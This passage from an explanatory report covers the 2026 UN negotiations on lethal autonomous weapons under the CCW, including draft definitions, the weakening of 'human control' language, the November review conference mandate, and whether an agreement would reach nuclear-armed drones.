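Article 8 of the convention offers a partial way around the veto. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority (at least 65 members) agrees, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. By September 2026, 70 members had said they supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so a single country might still block the protocol.

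### From informal meetings to an agreed text

Diplomats and experts met informally until 2016, when CCW members set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on eleven general principles in 2019 but failed to agree on a report in 2021. That December the members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023 they asked more specifically for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

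The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. He counted 30 days of formal meetings in three years, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the number of countries willing to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 meeting. But the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This wording would demand less, because an operator can exercise judgement and care before launching a drone and have no way to stop it afterwards. Some delegations objected that the term "human control" doesn't appear in the existing laws of war. Pakistan answered that the group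 should ask whether its safeguards could deal with the problems of this century, not whether the words were already in use.

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours revising the text and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. Austria joined the consensus but complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

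### Which weapons the text describes

The adopted text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the full wording.

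According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record before the adoption that "capable" applies to the whole description, so it does not matter what a weapon was designed for. The Hornet drone would count if it has a mode in which it searches for its own targets, even if its crew only ever used it to follow targets they had marked.

In den Bosch also tried to define "a specific group of targets", and drew much the same distinction as the Pentagon. A group is specific only if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined it themselves, and a weapon that picks its targets from a general category counts as autonomous. This doesn't fully settle the case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

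The legal scholar Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, argues that "operating together" may be too broad. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording might include any sensor in a network that could help to find a target. In den Bosch said that both versions meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this. If he is right, armed forces might have to legally review equipment that nobody considers a weapon.

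### What states would prohibit and what they would regulate

Many states favour a "two-tier" approach, with prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on others. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) endorsed it in a paper on behalf of 42 CCW members. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS shows what this would involve. It prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. It also prohibits using a weapon if its effects can't be "anticipated and limited" as that law requires.

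For the remaining weapons, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" means that the necessary control depends on the situation, so a weapon defending a ship in the open sea might need less than one searching a town. The draft lists ways to exercise control:

- A responsible chain of command assesses the legal consequences of an attack.
- Commanders limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
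- The weapon can't significantly change the parameters of its mission by itself.
- People can switch it off in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.

The draft gives no figures for these limits. States should also test the weapons under realistic conditions, train their operators and guard against automation bias.

By September, several provisions had been weakened or removed. The table draws on Human Rights Watch's account of the cuts, the drafts themselves and delegates' statements.

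| Subject | Drafts of December 2025 to July 2026 | Adopted text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Design and development | Included | No reference |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | No reference |
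| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Required in July | No reference |

The new word order in the first row matters because it avoids the phrase "human control", which the United States had rejected in March. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise this control directly or indirectly. Turkey's delegate went further and put on record that the term set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. In her view, even the word "must" in the text only reflected obligations a state already had.

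### The General Assembly vote of October 2026

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Red Cross describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Russia can't veto a General Assembly resolution, but the resolution isn't binding.

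Support for these resolutions has hardly changed since 2023, although they have become more demanding. The United Nations reported that the committee adopted the first one that year by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. That resolution only requested governments' views and a report. The 2025 version called for the Geneva group to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations, and the full Assembly passed it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025)).

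A vote for a resolution is a weak commitment, though. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, but by September only 76 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, to be completed within a year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

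Russia blocked formal sessions for much of the week by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to negotiate informally. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation was deliberately wasting time. But Notizie.it (2026) reports that a Brazilian diplomat said "some people are hiding behind Russia", and that two EU diplomats said the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were also resisting binding rules.

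The American delegation looked for a text that everyone could accept, but it opposed a binding treaty. It mentioned that Presidents Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen that week, had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. According to RBC-Ukraine, the United States proposed taking five years, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

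France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument". Both had signed the 2025 paper in favour of negotiations, but that paper also referred only to "an instrument". China's position is less clear. RBC-Ukraine lists it among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to, but in September China's delegate had asked only for a mandate acceptable to all.

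In the final hours Brazil, Austria, Belgium and Ireland gave way because they feared leaving without any agreement. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference agreed on "the elaboration of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" over the next two years. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak.

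The 2021 mandate also used the word "elaborate", so the word is less of a retreat than it seems. The group's task has changed from elaborating "possible measures" to elaborating an international instrument. The group will also recommend whether this instrument should become a binding protocol, and report to a meeting of the members in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was therefore still possible, while the Red Cross spoke of a missed opportunity, according to Anews. Both are right, but the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, and nothing in the mandate makes the reluctant states more likely to agree by then.

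### Is existing law enough?

Everyone in the talks accepts that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, that each state should decide how to exercise control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States prefers national guidelines and wants the group to explain how existing rules apply. India warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research.

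This position is fairly strong for a weapon like the Harpy, whose targets are almost always military. A commander who sends it over an area where he expects to hit civilians may already be breaking the law.

Existing law doesn't tell a commander how large an area a drone may search, or for how long. One army might let its drones search a single field for ten minutes, another might let them search a whole province for a day, and both could claim to have taken feasible precautions. Austria wants a treaty partly to avoid such differences between countries. Supporters of a treaty also worry about accountability. The law puts duties on people, not machines, and it may be hard to blame a commander for an attack he neither chose nor foresaw.

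The view that existing law suffices is hardest to defend for autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violating the law. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, but may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is still fighting. The ICRC also fears that police or armed groups would acquire these weapons. It therefore wants a ban on these weapons, which the draft did not contain.

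The Red Cross would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but not when it goes back to carrying schoolchildren. The December draft limited autonomous weapons to "military objects", but the July draft dropped even that limit.

The agreed elements mostly repeat existing law, so a treaty containing only these would change little. It would make more difference if it included the ban and the limit on targets that the Red Cross wants. The main producers might still not join, and members can leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently withdrew from the ban on anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia.

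### Would an agreement cover nuclear warheads?

The December draft doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Its definition opens with a phrase limiting it to "the scope of the application of the CCW". The phrase is in square brackets, which usually means that states have not agreed on it. In den Bosch likewise placed the adopted definition "within the framework of the CCW" in September. Neither the Red Cross's paper nor the 42 members' paper mentions the possibility of a nuclear payload. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, China and India all commented on the adopted text in September without mentioning one.

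Nuclear-armed states would almost certainly reject a reading of the convention that covers autonomous weapons with nuclear warheads, and such a reading goes against the convention's title. When Britain and France joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that protects civilians in war, they declared that its new rules applied only to conventional weapons. One could still argue that the convention covers any drone that picks its own targets, whatever the drone carries, because the convention doesn't define "conventional" and the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon does, not on its warhead.

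Even if the reading were accepted, most of the nuclear systems people worry about would remain outside the definition, because software doesn't choose their targets.

| Weapon | Does software choose the target? | Would a CCW agreement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Yes | Yes |
| Underwater drone that hunts warships with a nuclear warhead (hypothetical) | Yes | Probably not, because of its warhead |
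| Poseidon sent against a port | No | No |
| Nuclear-armed drone bomber with targets chosen by people (hypothetical) | No | No |
| Fully automatic retaliation system (hypothetical) | No | No |
| Conventional drone that hunts for nuclear missile trucks (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes |

The agreement might partly cover an aircraft that can carry both conventional and nuclear bombs. If the aircraft's software could select targets, its owner would have to review and test it for conventional missions, and the results would probably help with nuclear ones too. But the agreement would not require anyone to keep nuclear bombs off the aircraft.

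The last row shows a different problem. A conventional drone that hunts for missile trucks would meet the definition, but the drafts contain no rule against using it that way. The trucks are military by nature, so attacking them would be allowed even under the stricter rule that the Red Cross wants. Humanitarian law protects civilians from the direct effects of an attack, and it isn't designed to stop a nuclear power from reacting rashly to a threat to its arsenal.

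A nuclear-armed autonomous weapon would still be subject to the general laws of war. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that these laws apply to nuclear weapons and that using nuclear weapons would generally violate them. However, it could not decide whether their use would also be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, which is the situation nuclear-armed states say their weapons are for.

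The forums that deal with nuclear weapons have not closed the gap. The 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The opponents included six of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The first four have endorsed some form of human involvement in nuclear decisions, so they may have objected to other parts of the text or to the General Assembly's role. The resolution concerns command systems and would not stop a state from putting a nuclear warhead on a drone.

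### What the 2017 nuclear ban treaty adds

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, has been in force since 2021. Its parties promise never to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. This rules out nuclear-armed autonomous weapons, because the ban applies whether a person or a machine chooses the target, steers the vehicle or orders the launch.

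The parties also can't help anyone else do these things, and they can't allow nuclear weapons on their territory. For example, a party could not supply navigation software for Russia's Poseidon or let Russia place a Poseidon on the seabed off the party's own coast. But it could build a similar vehicle without a nuclear warhead, because the treaty bans nuclear weapons but not the vehicles that might carry them.

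More than 70 countries have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The treaty binds only its members, so it prohibits nuclear-armed drones only for countries that have no nuclear warheads.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may help explain why nobody has raised nuclear payloads in Geneva. Of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in November, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama are parties to it, and Brazil has signed it. They may see little need for a second ban, and might not want a rule against autonomous nuclear weapons to imply that other nuclear weapons are acceptable. All nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea belong to the CCW and could veto any text that restricted their arsenals. A nuclear clause could therefore end whatever chance supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have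 of reaching consensus in 2028.

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW, which requires consensus. Supporters of the nuclear ban negotiated theirs under General Assembly rules that allowed majority votes. A treaty negotiated this way could also cover nuclear weapons. But South Africa, which supports negotiations, has warned against moving them to another forum, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 talks on the nuclear ban.
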